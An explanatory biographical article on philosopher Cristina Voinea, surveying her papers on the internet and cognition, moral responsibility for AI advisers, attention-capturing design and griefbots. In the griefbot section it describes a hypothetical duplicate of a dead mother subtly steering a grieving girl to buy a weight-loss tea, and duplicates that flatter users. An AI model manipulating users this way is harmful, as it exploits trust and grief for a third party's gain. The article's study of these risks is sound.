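# Cristina Voinea: a philosopher of digital technology, from Bucharest to Oxford

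## Education, posts and research funding

Cristina Voinea is a Romanian philosopher who studies how the internet and artificial intelligence affect people's well-being, responsibilities and relationships. She took her doctorate in Bucharest and is now a Senior Research Fellow at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which specialises in practical ethics, the study of concrete moral problems in medicine, technology and public life. Her best-known papers are about digital duplicates, which are AI systems built to imitate a particular person, living or dead. They are usually built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system such as ChatGPT that is trained on very large amounts of text to produce and answer text.

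According to her profile at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, her work falls between digital ethics, AI ethics, and moral and political philosophy. She currently studies relationships between people and AI systems, well-being in digital environments, and the use of AI in care and decision-making. She publishes in journals of bioethics (*Bioethics*, *The American Journal of Bioethics*) and the philosophy of technology. Other Romanian academics share her surname, so the safest way to identify her papers is by her ORCID researcher ID, 0000-0003-4654-0697.

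### Bucharest

Voinea received her doctorate from the University of Bucharest in 2019, according to an earlier profile from the Uehiro Oxford Institute. Neither that profile nor the current one includes her thesis title, supervisor or earlier degrees.

In a thirteen-page article in Romanian from the same year, *A critique of instrumentalism and technological determinism. The case of the Internet*, Voinea (2019) criticised two views of technology that she thought still dominated public debate and shaped policy: that it is a neutral tool, and that it drives social change by itself. The abstract does not mention a thesis, so it is unclear whether the article came out of hers.

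By April 2020 Voinea was affiliated with the Bucharest University of Economic Studies, a different institution from the one that awarded her doctorate. *The Internet as Cognitive Enhancement* (Voinea, Vică and colleagues, 2020), a paper on whether internet access makes people think better, lists that university's Department of Philosophy and Social Sciences as its first address. The address must be hers, since her three co-authors worked at the University of Bucharest or at Oxford and Melbourne. No rank or start date appears beside it, and her Oxford profiles omit all her Romanian posts, so it is unclear what she taught there and for how long.

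One of those three co-authors was Julian Savulescu, of what was then called the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Voinea was publishing with an Oxford researcher more than three years before she moved there.

Philosophers in Bucharest and Oxford also had older ties. Toni Gibea's *Bucharest – Oxford Workshop in Applied Ethics*, a summary for the Oxford centre's blog, describes an early joint meeting in Oxford. Emilian Mihailov of Bucharest spoke on doping in chess. His colleague Constantin Vică argued that care robots should be sensitive, emotional companions to the people they look after, and Savulescu and Ingmar Persson defended the idea of using biomedical means to improve people's morals. The speakers Gibea names include several of Voinea's later co-authors, but not Voinea herself.

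The Romanian host was the Research Centre in Applied Ethics, part of the University of Bucharest's Faculty of Philosophy. Voinea's link to the centre is easiest to document from recent papers, discussed below.

### The Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship

In September 2023 Voinea took up a Marie Skłodowska-Curie Postdoctoral Fellowship at Oxford. This European Union award funds researchers with a doctorate to carry out their own project at a host institution, usually for up to two years and normally in a country where they have not recently lived.

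Voinea's project, on which she was principal investigator, ran from 1 September 2023 to 1 September 2025. The project's page on the Uehiro Oxford Institute website, *Well-being in the Digital World*, lists the European Commission (grant 101102749) and UK Research and Innovation, the British public funding body (grant EP/Y027973/1), as funders, but does not give the amounts.

The project description starts with the case for digital technologies. They make many activities more efficient, which frees time for other things that contribute to well-being. They also let people act and communicate in ways they could not before, and make information easier to find and share.

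The harms on the list are more varied:

- Internet services, apps and LLMs distract users from their purposes by instilling habits and goals that the users never deliberately chose.
- They spread false information, which leads in the end to polarisation and radicalisation.
- They weaken social cohesion and democracies.
- They cause deskilling, "be it cognitive or moral". Moral deskilling here would mean that people who hand their judgements to a machine get worse at making them.

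Some of these harms affect individuals and others affect a whole society, and it isn't obvious that a single account of well-being can cover both. The description is a funding summary and contains no argument on this point, or proof that the technologies cause the harms listed. The stated objective is a "philosophically informed account" of how digital technologies affect well-being, one that policymakers and designers could use.

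The page lists six publications. Two continue her work with Vică. *Digital Slot Machines* (2024), also written with Lavinia Marin, is about social media and attention, and *Paternalistic AI* (2024), also written with T. Wangmo, is about AI in the care of older people. Voinea wrote *On Grief and Griefbots* (2024) alone. A griefbot is a digital duplicate of a dead person, made for the bereaved to talk to. Two more papers came from the Oxford collaboration. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), whose first author is Alberto Giubilini, is about LLMs as aids to self-knowledge, and *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (2025) is about whether a digital duplicate could serve some of the purposes for which people want longer lives. The sixth publication is a handbook chapter on teaching ethics to engineers. The page also links to two posts for the Oxford blog, one on griefbots and one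 on political campaigns that aim different messages at different voters.

During the fellowship, Voinea moved quite quickly from social media, the older topic, towards chatbots that imitate people. She seems to have planned to cover both from the beginning. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024), she says she will study tools "ranging from social media platforms to Large Language Models", and names the papers on attention and griefbots as the groundwork.

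According to the same report, she won the prize for best abstract at the Second International Conference on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Porto in November 2023. The Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, also invited her to advise its committee on culture, science, education and media in a consultation on threats to well-being in digital environments. The consultation focused particularly on the metaverse, the idea of shared virtual worlds where people would meet and work.

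### From centre to institute

While Voinea worked at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, it became the Uehiro Oxford Institute. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had founded the centre, which celebrated its twentieth anniversary in 2023. Its main backer was the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese charity. In February 2024 the foundation's chairman, Tetsuji Uehiro, and Oxford's vice-chancellor, Irene Tracey, signed a gift agreement in Tokyo to establish the institute from 1 October of that year. According to the centre's report, the institute would be large enough to sit directly within the university's Humanities Division, independent of any faculty. The centre's staff published 147 journal articles in the year the report covered.

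### Present post, Romanian funding and a planned book

After the fellowship Voinea stayed on in Oxford as a Senior Research Fellow. Her profile has no start date for the post.

She has also kept ties to Bucharest. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), a paper she wrote with Register and colleagues on who is responsible when conversations with chatbots end in harm, lists her at both the Uehiro Oxford Institute and the Research Centre in Applied Ethics in Bucharest. A paper of hers from August 2025 lists only the Oxford affiliation, but she may already have joined the Bucharest centre by then, since authors often leave out a secondary affiliation.

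Romania's research ministry funded Voinea's part of the 2026 paper through a European project called NIHAI, short for "Norms in language-based Human-AI Interaction". The project, led by Markus Kneer of the University of Graz, studies what people expect from conversations with AI, how they react when a system breaks those expectations, and whether these expectations and reactions differ between languages and cultures. The researchers then want to write design guidelines and test them with companies. The project page, *NIHAI*, published by HERA, a network of European funders of humanities research, lists Voinea as a team member at the University of Bucharest and does not mention Oxford. It includes the 2026 paper among the project's first four publications.

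Voinea is also co-writing a book on the ethics of personalising LLMs. As of September 2026, her profile at the Uehiro Oxford Institute listed the book as under contract but did not give its title, publisher, publication date or co-authors.

### What it means to personalise an LLM

A personalised LLM is a language model adapted to one person, whereas a general-purpose LLM is trained on text by an enormous number of writers and doesn't sound like any one of them. Developers have two main ways to personalise a model. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on a much smaller collection of text, in this case one person's emails, messages, letters or publications. This adjusts the model's internal numerical settings so that its answers are closer to that person's vocabulary and habits of thought. In retrieval, developers leave those settings alone and connect the model to a searchable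 store of the person's texts. When a user asks a question, the software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, so that the answer can draw on, for example, a letter the person wrote about a holiday. Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, propose combining the two methods, using all the authorised text that a person has written or that describes them. If the model is meant to answer as that person would, the result is a digital duplicate.

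The quality of the imitation depends on the underlying model and the text. In *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) point out that the text always comes from a particular context. A duplicate of your grandfather made from his conversations with you would differ from one made from his conversations with his drinking companions, and neither could include thoughts he never shared with anyone. Voinea and her colleagues also distinguish duplicates with a narrow task, such as drafting academic prose in one scholar's style, from "relational" ones, which take the place of a friend, parent or partner and need far more private material, such as texts, voice messages and diaries.

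### Two circles of co-authors

Voinea writes most of her papers with other people, and her regular co-authors fall into two groups.

The Oxford group is now only partly based in Oxford. At the time of the 2023-24 report, Julian Savulescu held Oxford's Uehiro Chair in Practical Ethics and also directed the Centre for Biomedical Ethics at the National University of Singapore. Brian Earp, who works on bioethics and moral psychology, directs a neuroethics centre that the two universities share. In the 2026 chatbot paper, he and Savulescu list only Singapore addresses. Sebastian Porsdam Mann works on law and bioscience at the University of Copenhagen and has a second affiliation with Oxford's Faculty of Law.

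In Bucharest, Voinea has written most often with Constantin Vică, a philosopher at the University of Bucharest who also co-wrote papers with her during her Oxford years. Emilian Mihailov, an associate professor there, studies people's moral intuitions about human enhancement and directs the Research Centre in Applied Ethics, according to the website of BioXPhi, an Oxford research group on moral psychology. Radu Uszkai is at the Bucharest University of Economic Studies, where Voinea was affiliated in 2020, and his CV lists him as a member of the applied ethics centre (Uszkai 2024).

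Mihaela Constantinescu, a lecturer in philosophy at the University of Bucharest, is the applied ethics centre's executive director. She wrote her doctorate on the moral responsibility of organisations. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she leads the Romanian team in NIHAI. It also lists three papers she published with Voinea, Uszkai and Vică in 2021 and 2022: one on what "responsible AI" means, one on friendships between children and robots, and one on who is to blame when an artificial moral adviser (an AI system meant to help people reason about what they ought to do) gives bad advice.

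## Work with Bucharest colleagues on the internet and responsibility for AI

In Bucharest, Voinea wrote mainly about whether the internet makes people think better and who is responsible for what AI systems do. Her answers to both questions depend on a more general view of technology that she set out in two papers in 2019.

### Technology as a moral choice

In a Romanian-language paper, Voinea criticised the views that the internet is a neutral tool and that it develops by its own necessity. She started from its technical infrastructure and argued that the hardware alone can't explain why the internet has been so disruptive. She presented the paper as only a first step towards clarifying what role technologies play.

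In *Artificial Intelligence, Robots and the Ethics of the Future* (2019), Constantin Vică and Voinea argue that every choice about future technology is a moral choice, because it affects who will gain or lose power, wealth or status. They argue mainly against "inevitabilism", the belief that technical progress will shape the future whatever anyone decides, which they associate with Silicon Valley. They reply that duty and responsibility concern acts that people haven't yet performed, and that duties make sense only if people are free to act in different ways. In their view, anyone who treats the future as settled gives up that freedom, much as people once did when they consulted oracles.

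The authors then work through two scenarios. In one, machines take most jobs, and the moral question is who has a duty of care towards the people who lose them. They suggest taxing robots and the owners of AI systems to pay for a basic income, on the grounds that the data people produce online is a kind of labour. But they worry that people without work might not be free, and that an income that depends on their data might subjugate them further.

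The other scenario is love between people and robots. If a robot can't return a person's feelings, the person may become dependent on it, and the manufacturer could exploit that dependence, for example by having the robot recommend products. Voinea returns to such one-sided relationships in her later work on chatbots.

The paper is better at showing that someone is choosing than at explaining how anyone else could change the choice. Its proposals would require completely reforming the state, markets and private property, and the paper itself calls the result a utopia.

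### Does the internet make people think better?

In *The Internet as Cognitive Enhancement* (2020), Voinea, Vică, Emilian Mihailov and Julian Savulescu examine the claim, popular among philosophers of human enhancement, that the internet enhances cognition. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had ranked the web and email among the most powerful software for improving thought, and Allen Buchanan had compared the internet to literacy and numeracy. Savulescu himself had written with Ingmar Persson in 2008 that connecting minds and information online was the most realistic way to enhance cognition substantially, so he was partly revising his own position.

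The authors define cognition as taking in, selecting, understanding and remembering information, and using it to guide action. A technology enhances cognition if it makes people better at these things. The authors think enthusiasts are wrong to assume that more information leads to more knowledge.

People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, and past a certain point extra information makes their decisions less accurate. When they have too much to process, they take shortcuts, such as keeping whatever fits their existing views or whatever they read first. Librarians make information easier to process by classifying every new item. Online, anyone can add and label anything, and the big platforms' algorithms rank it by how well it holds attention or sells advertising.

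Much of this information is also false, and reliable and unreliable pages look alike. Voinea and her colleagues cite a study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, who found that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than truths, probably because they were more novel. But they think others have exaggerated the effects of echo chambers, groups in which like-minded people reinforce one another's beliefs, and they cite evidence that social media also exposes people to opposing views.

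The last part of the argument is about persuasive design, which exploits psychological biases to capture attention. Endless feeds, for example, encourage compulsive use by rewarding people irregularly. Following the technology ethicist James Williams, Voinea and her colleagues describe three kinds of harm. Notifications interrupt people's immediate tasks. The pursuit of likes can draw people away from relationships they value more. Over time, people may become worse at reflecting and setting goals.

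The authors propose three remedies and want to use them together:

- Schools and universities should teach information literacy, including how platforms manipulate their users and who profits.
- Large groups of users should rate the reliability of websites. This works best when the raters have different views and judge independently, because their errors then tend to cancel out.
- AI companions should find relevant information for users and warn them when a site is manipulating them. The authors insist on open-source software, so that the companion doesn't become another means of surveillance.

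Voinea and her co-authors set aside the internet's effect on memory, and an obvious objection is that this leaves out one of the internet's main benefits. Heersmink's *The Internet, Cognitive Enhancement, and the Values of Cognition* discusses the "Google effect", the alleged tendency to put less effort into remembering information that is available online. Some researchers think this is useful because it frees the mind for other tasks. Voinea and her co-authors mention this idea but say the evidence is too weak to settle it either way.

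That would matter less if their conclusion were modest throughout. They say in the abstract that the internet "currently fails to enhance cognition", but they end by saying only that its potential is less clear than people had assumed. The evidence supports the weaker claim. Most of it concerns social networks and similar platforms, as they acknowledge, and a study of retweets measures how news spreads, not how well its readers think. To show that the internet fails overall, they would have to compare these harms with benefits such as looking up a medical paper in seconds.

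### Aristotle and "responsible AI"

People use the phrase "responsible AI" for concerns ranging from privacy to the duties of engineers. In *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI*, Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues (2021) ask what the phrase would mean in the strict moral sense, in which a responsible agent can deserve praise or blame.

Many philosophers won't blame the machine, because it has no consciousness or understanding of moral norms. But it's hard to blame the people who made it, because a system that learns from data may do things its programmers couldn't have foreseen. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. It's also difficult to work out anyone's share of the responsibility when so many people and pieces of software contribute to the result.

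One response is to program moral rules into the system, such as Kant's principles or the utilitarian rule of producing the most happiness. The authors reject this "top-down" approach because Kant's theory applies only to beings that can set moral laws for themselves, rules can conflict, and moral judgements vary with the situation and the culture. They cite the Moral Machine experiment, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. It found three groups of countries with systematically different preferences, for example about how much priority to give to the young.

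They turn instead to Aristotle, who judged actions by the character they come from. He distinguished two types of virtue:

- **Ethical virtues** are good traits of character, such as courage. They develop out of natural appetites and desires, and people acquire them through practice, at first by imitating someone virtuous or with guidance from family and community.
- **Dianoetic virtues** are excellences of the intellect. Aristotle's list is *episteme* (scientific knowledge), *nous* (the grasp of first principles), *sophia* (theoretical wisdom), *techne* (skill in making things) and *phronesis* (practical wisdom).

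Practical wisdom is the most important of these for the argument, because it connects the intellect with character. It is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well. A generous person without practical wisdom might give money to a friend who will gamble it away.

The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "the hard problem of context", which the authors don't define. Judging by their argument, they seem to mean that the right action depends on the circumstances, that no set of rules can cover every circumstance in advance, and that it takes practical wisdom to tell which ones matter.

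The authors accept that a machine might have *episteme* or *nous*, which they think require only study. They deny that it could have practical wisdom, which takes practice. They also point out that it has no appetites or desires from which ethical virtues could develop. They conclude that AI can't be a moral agent, so responsibility stays with people.

The point about practice is the weaker of the two, because machine learning systems do learn from large numbers of cases, and some philosophers think virtue ethics suits them for this reason. It's harder to see how a machine could overcome its lack of desires.

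Voinea and her colleagues want developers to have ethical advice throughout a project, and training that uses stories and thought experiments to exercise their moral imagination. They also want companies to change, citing Aristotle's view that it is almost impossible to become virtuous in an immoral environment.

The authors themselves raise the most serious difficulty, which they call "the elephant in the room". Nobody can guarantee that a system that learns from data will always make ethical decisions, however virtuous its developers are. They reply that we should compare their proposal with the available alternatives, not with a perfect solution. That's fair, but they offer no evidence that training in virtue would work better than those alternatives. They cite research suggesting that codes of ethics make no difference to software developers' decisions, and training in virtue might not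 make a difference either.

The responsibility gap also reappears. Aristotle excuses people who couldn't reasonably have known what would happen. A conscientious developer whose system does something unforeseeable would seem to be excused too, which would leave nobody to blame.

### Can an artificial moral adviser be responsible?

Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues returned to Aristotle in 2022 with *Blame It on the AI?*, which asks who is responsible when someone acts on the advice of an artificial moral adviser. They had in mind a hypothetical phone app that Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini had proposed in 2018. The app would ask users what they thought was right in various situations, work out moral rules that suited them, and give advice within limits set by moral experts.

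Aristotle thought people deserve praise or blame for what they do voluntarily and after deliberation. He excused people who act by force, like sailors whose ship the wind blows off course. He also excused some who act in ignorance, like someone who offers a thirsty person a drink without knowing that it's poisoned, provided they regret it afterwards. Someone compelled to do something shameful, for example by a tyrant who threatens to kill their family, may also have an excuse, but only if they take no pleasure in the act, no human being could resist the pressure, and refusing would do more harm.

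From this the authors derive four conditions for moral responsibility:

1. **Causation:** the agent brings about the outcome through an action, or a failure to act, that the agent initiated and controlled.
2. **Freedom:** the agent acts on their own will and intention, without physical or psychological coercion.
3. **Knowledge:** the agent knows the relevant details of the situation.
4. **Deliberation:** the agent can judge the moral significance of acting or not acting.

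Anything that meets the conditions of causation and freedom is an agent, and an agent that also meets the conditions of knowledge and deliberation is a moral agent. The authors arrange the conditions in a flowchart, the Moral Responsibility Test, and write it out as a short program that an adviser app could use to help people examine their decisions. They accept that responsibility comes in degrees but have no formula for how fully an agent must meet each condition.

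They apply the test to a case adapted from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do nothing, Zack will die and his organs will save three people. If they intervene, he has a chance of living another ten years with a low quality of life. Zack left no instructions, but he is a committed utilitarian who has always put other people first. Adam doesn't know what to do, so he asks the app and follows its advice.

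Voinea and her co-authors conclude that the app fails on all four counts. Adam chose to consult it and then to act on its advice, so it was only an instrument in a chain of events that he started. Its training data and Adam's stated preferences limit the advice it can give. It depends on what Adam tells it about Zack, and it has no experience of life to help it ask the right questions. For the same reason it lacks practical wisdom, so it can't really deliberate.

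The argument about freedom is the least convincing. The paper compares the app to a voter who has received a death threat rather than to one who has read a newspaper article. But a threat works by making people act against what they want, and the app doesn't want anything. Its training is more like an upbringing, which shapes people's values without excusing what they do.

Causation raises a similar problem, since a human adviser would also be joining a chain of events that Adam started. The authors reply that a human can act for purposes of their own. If that's the difference, both conditions depend largely on whether a machine could have its own purposes. The philosopher Christian List has argued that AI systems needing little or no human input while in use are "new loci of agency". The authors respond only in a footnote, saying that even such systems would fail their test.

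The knowledge condition has become easier to meet since 2022. The authors admit that an app could gather relevant details if it were designed to ask for them, and chatbots now routinely ask follow-up questions. But chatbots still have no personal history to draw on, and that part of the argument has held up best.

If the app isn't responsible, Adam can't pass the blame to it. He may even deserve more blame than if he had decided alone. The paper argues that a good adviser helps its users understand their situation and think it through, so users who still choose badly have less of an excuse, and those who choose well deserve more praise. It leaves for later the question of how Adam should share responsibility with the app's developers.

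In *Responsibility Attribution Problems in Companies* (2021), Uszkai, Voinea and Gibea apply the same reasoning to business. They argue that managers shouldn't hand their moral decisions to artificial advisers, and that companies will still need ethics officers and consultants.

The Bucharest group has not changed its mind. On the website of SEFI, the European Society for Engineering Education, Vică recalls the research project he, Constantinescu, Voinea and Uszkai worked on from 2020 to 2022. He says they concluded that AI systems can't be accountable, however good deep learning becomes, and that responsibility "remains a purely human affair".

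### Attention, care and moral advice after the move to Oxford

Voinea kept working on these subjects at Oxford. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue that AI moral advisers should question their users and prompt them to think, because people who simply obey a machine gain no moral understanding and may lose the skill of judging for themselves. They therefore prefer a "Socratic" adviser, which discusses the problem with the user, to the one Giubilini and Savulescu proposed.

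*Digital Slot Machines* develops the earlier argument about persuasive design. Voinea and her colleagues introduce the term "attentional scaffold" for anything designed that systematically influences what people pay attention to. A phone reminder is a beneficial scaffold because it serves a goal you chose, while a slot machine is a hostile one because it harms the gambler to benefit the casino. Voinea and her colleagues argue that social media platforms are hostile too, because they deliver rewards such as emotionally charged posts, likes and comments at irregular intervals. The emotions in such posts can also spread from individuals to whole groups, as in online moral outrage, the subject of a 2023 paper Voinea co-wrote.

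In the surveys they cite, 36% of American teenagers and 32% of adults said they spent too much time on social media, so the harm is common but far from universal. Their definition is also a little awkward. A scaffold counts as hostile, rather than just accidentally harmful, only if the harm comes from an exploitative design, yet they say the algorithms are made only to maximise engagement, not to get people addicted. "Hostile" describes the companies that choose this goal better than it describes the algorithms.

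Voinea's other 2024 paper with Vică, *Paternalistic AI: the case of aged care*, is about paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. This is a particular risk in the care of older people, where a system that monitors someone at home might, for example, alert relatives against that person's wishes. By the standards of *Blame It on the AI?*, the system couldn't be to blame for this, so any blame would fall on the people who designed, installed or relied on it.

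## Griefbots and the identity of the bereaved

Voinea's earlier papers mostly discuss systems that give advice or compete for attention, but a griefbot imitates a dead person the user loved. Her *On Grief and Griefbots* appeared as a draft on the Oxford centre's blog in November 2023, two months after her fellowship began, and the philosophy journal *Think* published it almost unchanged the following March. Start-ups were already selling griefbots. HereAfter AI, for example, interviews people about their lives and builds digital duplicates for them to leave to their families. Voinea thought these companies were releasing products first and dealing with the harms later, so she asked whether griefbots help or hinder grieving.

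In August 2025 she returned to the subject in *Bioethics* with Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Julian Savulescu and Brian Earp. This time they asked how talking to a duplicate might change the user.

### Grief as learning

Voinea first discusses ancient philosophers, who mostly wanted people to grieve less. Socrates scolded his friends for crying before his execution. Epictetus advised anyone kissing their wife or child to remember that they were kissing a mortal. Seneca allowed tears but no wailing. Voinea then turns to two modern accounts in which grief, however painful, has a purpose.

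According to the clinical psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor, the brain constantly predicts what will happen next, and a close bond teaches it to expect the other person to be around. That expectation outlasts the death, but the brain also stores memories that contradict it, such as the funeral or the moment the news came. While the two conflict, people still feel the urge to phone someone they have just buried. O'Connor calls this the "gone-but-also-everlasting" model. She describes grieving as the slow process by which the brain updates its picture of the world and replaces old habits with new ones.

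Michael Cholbi, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, gives the other account. In his view, we grieve for people who have become part of our practical identities, meaning the values, commitments and roles by which we understand and value ourselves. Voinea explains this with Robert Nozick's idea that a loving relationship contains a "me", a "you" and a "we", and a death leaves a "me" that no longer makes much sense alone. Grief is a way of gaining self-knowledge, because mourners ask what they valued in the relationship and how their lives will go on.

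The two accounts describe different lessons, though Voinea presents them as much the same. In O'Connor's, people learn that someone is gone, while in Cholbi's they learn what that person meant to them and who they themselves are now. A widower could learn one without the other. The difference matters because Voinea's worry about griefbots fits O'Connor's account best, and her hope for them fits Cholbi's.

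### The essay's case against griefbots, and for them

Unlike a photograph, a griefbot answers questions, makes jokes, responds to the user's mood and can be surprising. Voinea thinks these qualities make it feel real and could also disrupt grieving. She worries that users will know their mother is dead and still feel, during the conversation, that she is there. Voinea doesn't expect them to start believing that the dead live on inside a computer. In O'Connor's terms, each chat would reinforce the expectation that the brain has to unlearn. Users might then struggle to accept the death or to build a meaningful life after it.

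Her case in favour starts with a more generous reading of Epictetus and Seneca. Perhaps they meant only that we should remember that other people will die, not that we should avoid making them central to our lives. We can then love them wholeheartedly and, after their death, keep alive the qualities we valued in them. But as we forget what someone was like, we also forget what we were like with them. Voinea argues that photos and letters bring back the person's image but can't recreate the "we", whereas a conversation might. Her example is a chatbot with her father's voice, which could remind her how good it felt to be protected and how much his calm comforted her. She might then try to bring the same protection and calm to her other relationships.

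She has in mind occasional, brief chats, and wants users to keep some distance and not expect a full reunion. She also imagines a chatbot that imitates the parent flawlessly, which is a big assumption.

The essay ends with demands on designers. Companies should anticipate harms before they release a product, be open about how griefbots work and what they do with people's data, and constantly remind users that a griefbot has no intentions or consciousness. The last demand doesn't fit her own worry very well, because someone who feels a presence that they know isn't there doesn't lack information. If the reminders did dispel the feeling of presence, they would presumably also spoil the feeling of being protected.

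### Practical identity and relational duplicates

In *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity*, Voinea and colleagues present Cholbi's view first. They separate practical identity from the metaphysical question of what makes someone the same person at seventy as at seven. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they define practical identity as the "description under which you value yourself". It gives people reasons to act. Someone who thinks of herself as a good daughter, for example, has a reason to visit her mother.

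Much of this identity depends on other people. Following Charles Taylor, the authors say we work out who we are in dialogue with those who matter to us, and that the dialogue continues in our heads after they die. A death can therefore leave survivors unsure who they are. Some bereaved parents feel "like a parent and not like a parent simultaneously". The authors judge an outcome good if it leaves the bereaved with an "inhabitable" identity, a term they take from Emily Postan for a sense of self that is coherent, stable, meaningful and comfortable to live with.

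This is why the authors focus on relational duplicates, which enter the kind of relationship in which people's identities form, rather than task-specific ones, such as a model that predicts which treatment an unconscious patient would have wanted. Griefbots are their main example. They doubt that developers should merge everything known about a person into a single relational duplicate, since a grandmother's duplicate might then talk to her grandchildren the way she once talked to her lovers. They take no position on whether anyone can have a "real" relationship with a machine, because their argument relies only on the fact that people already treat chatbots as friends and partners.

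### Two benefits and two risks

Psychologists have found that mourners can adjust better if they change their relationship with the dead person than if they try to end it. People talk at gravesides, keep up shared habits and hold imaginary conversations. Krueger and Osler, in *Communing with the Dead Online* (2022), had already argued that chatbots could support these "continuing bonds" for some people. Voinea and colleagues add that regular conversations with a duplicate of the dead person could give mourners time to adjust the habits that used to support their sense of self, until it is coherent again. They quote a woman who used a chatbot of her dead mother and said the point was to refresh her memory, not to connect with the bot.

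The second benefit is continuity of values, which builds on the essay's example of the father. A teenage girl whose father dies may eventually forget how it felt to be loved and guided by him. A duplicate with his tone, jokes and advice could remind her of the values and commitments he taught her.

But the same conversations could hold her back. After a loss, people normally have to revise their values and their idea of themselves. A duplicate is always available and patient, mostly says what the user wants to hear, and keeps replaying one idealised version of the relationship. The authors call the possible result "identity stasis", a frozen self-image that no longer fits the person's life. They draw on the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger, who stresses how much we need other people's feedback. In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* (2026), she explains that you might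 think you're funny because people laugh at your jokes, or stubborn because they call you stubborn. A duplicate that only agrees with its user doesn't give her the feedback she needs to correct her view of herself.

The other risk is "identity subversion", in which a third party uses the duplicate to change the user for its own purposes. The authors imagine a girl with weight problems who talks to a duplicate of her dead mother when she misses her and needs advice. During one conversation, the digital mother subtly tells her to buy a new weight-loss tea. The girl trusts the advice because it seems to come from her mother, but it serves a company. The authors fear that such influence could slowly change someone's values and goals. Real parents change their children too, but they share a history with them and usually care how their lives go.

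O'Connor told Dazed (2026) that continuing bonds are "a very powerful motivator", and companies selling to the bereaved have an obvious reason to exploit those bonds. Still, the tea is a better example of manipulation than of a changed identity. One bad purchase needn't alter what the girl values, and the authors give no case in which the slower change in identity has happened.

### Cholbi's objection

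Cholbi, whose account of grief Voinea relied on in her essay, criticizes griefbots on two grounds, according to Voinea and colleagues. He thinks they're superfluous, because photos, videos and letters already help people revisit the past, and show who the dead were more vividly than griefbots do. He also thinks they're harmful, because mourners remember selectively, according to their emotional needs, and a griefbot can overwhelm them with an almost unlimited supply of material about the dead person.

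The authors reply that users can control this by choosing the training data or by steering the conversation. They add that Cholbi has missed the main purpose of a duplicate. Besides helping people remember the dead as they were, it can help them remember who they themselves were, and still are, because of the person they lost.

The reply about control answers the complaint about too much information, but it makes stasis more likely. A daughter who keeps only the parts of her father she wants to relive is writing the idealised script that the authors warn about. The reply about purpose is stronger, because letters and photos can't respond. But accuracy still matters, because it's hard to see how a duplicate that doesn't behave much like her father could remind her of who she was with him.

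Cholbi (2024), in *Memory and Mimesis in Our Relationships with Posthumous Avatars*, accepts that griefbots can have short-term therapeutic benefits. He doubts that they can sustain a long-term bond, because people will expect an authentic, open-ended relationship in which each side changes the other. His view is compatible with the adjustment period that Voinea and her co-authors describe, but it counts against the idea of a daughter using her father's duplicate for years to hold on to his values. Campbell, Liu and Nyholm (2025), in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?*, take an intermediate position, arguing that talking to a chatbot can't continue the original relationship but might support a continuing bond.

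### What changed between the essay and the paper

The essay is about whether griefbots interfere with grieving. The paper explicitly treats stasis as a failure to revise one's identity, not as prolonged grief. It also extends much of the argument to duplicates of living people. Manipulation, which the essay raised only in a couple of unanswered questions, is one of the two main risks in the paper.

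Voinea's picture of the technology changed too. The essay describes griefbots as unpredictable and constantly learning, with the danger that they feel too alive. In the paper, they produce variations on a single script, and the concern is that they never really change. Both descriptions could fit the same chatbot, since it could keep producing new sentences while the relationship stays the same. But the two dangers call for different remedies, so the design demands changed as well. The 2025 paper proposes duplicates that support self-reflection, put users' long-term interests ahead of engagement, and refer them to real people for what a machine can't provide.

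The authors also suggest that these interactions should "maybe only be mediated through a trained counsellor or therapist". This is a big step from the private chat with a digital father that Voinea imagined in 2023, and they give it only one hedged sentence. A therapist might well notice that a client has been stuck for a year, but would be less likely to notice one remark about tea unless they read every conversation.

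### What griefbot users report

There is little evidence about actual users. The researcher Anna Xygkou said in the science magazine Undark (2024) that most of the mourners she had interviewed talked to their chatbots for less than a year, as a transitional stage when their grief was most intense. This is encouraging about stasis, but she and her colleagues interviewed only ten people, and some used chatbots as listeners or friends rather than as imitations of the dead. The woman Voinea and her co-authors quote, who had a chatbot of her mother, comes from the same study.

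The science writer David Berreby, interviewed for Scientific American's *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process*, describes a small study, possibly the same one, in which users felt better about seeing other people after talking to a griefbot. He also tried several griefbots of his father. He never felt that he was talking to his father, but he found the conversations useful for thinking through things he'd been wondering about.

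The most relevant recent study, Li and Lan's *Remember You* (2026), draws on interviews with 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for at least a month, and some for two years. Most said it brought emotional relief. One woman felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the duplicate felt like being forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real. Many were wary of relying on the griefbot too much, and its mistakes tended to break the illusion. These findings fit the hope for an adjustment period, as long as people feel better because they are adjusting and not because they are putting it off, but the interviews can't show which is happening.

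Other interviewees are closer to stasis. One man showed his grandfather's duplicate new photos of his village and described this as a continuation of the relationship, as if his grandfather were still alive. Another attributed the memory lapses of his uncle's duplicate to his uncle's age. A woman corrected her father's duplicate when it sounded wrong ("Dad, you never used to talk to me this way"). She also said she would gradually forget how stern he had been, because she didn't want him to become like that. So users do curate, as Voinea and her colleagues said they could in their reply to Cholbi, but this woman is preserving a less stern father than the one she had.

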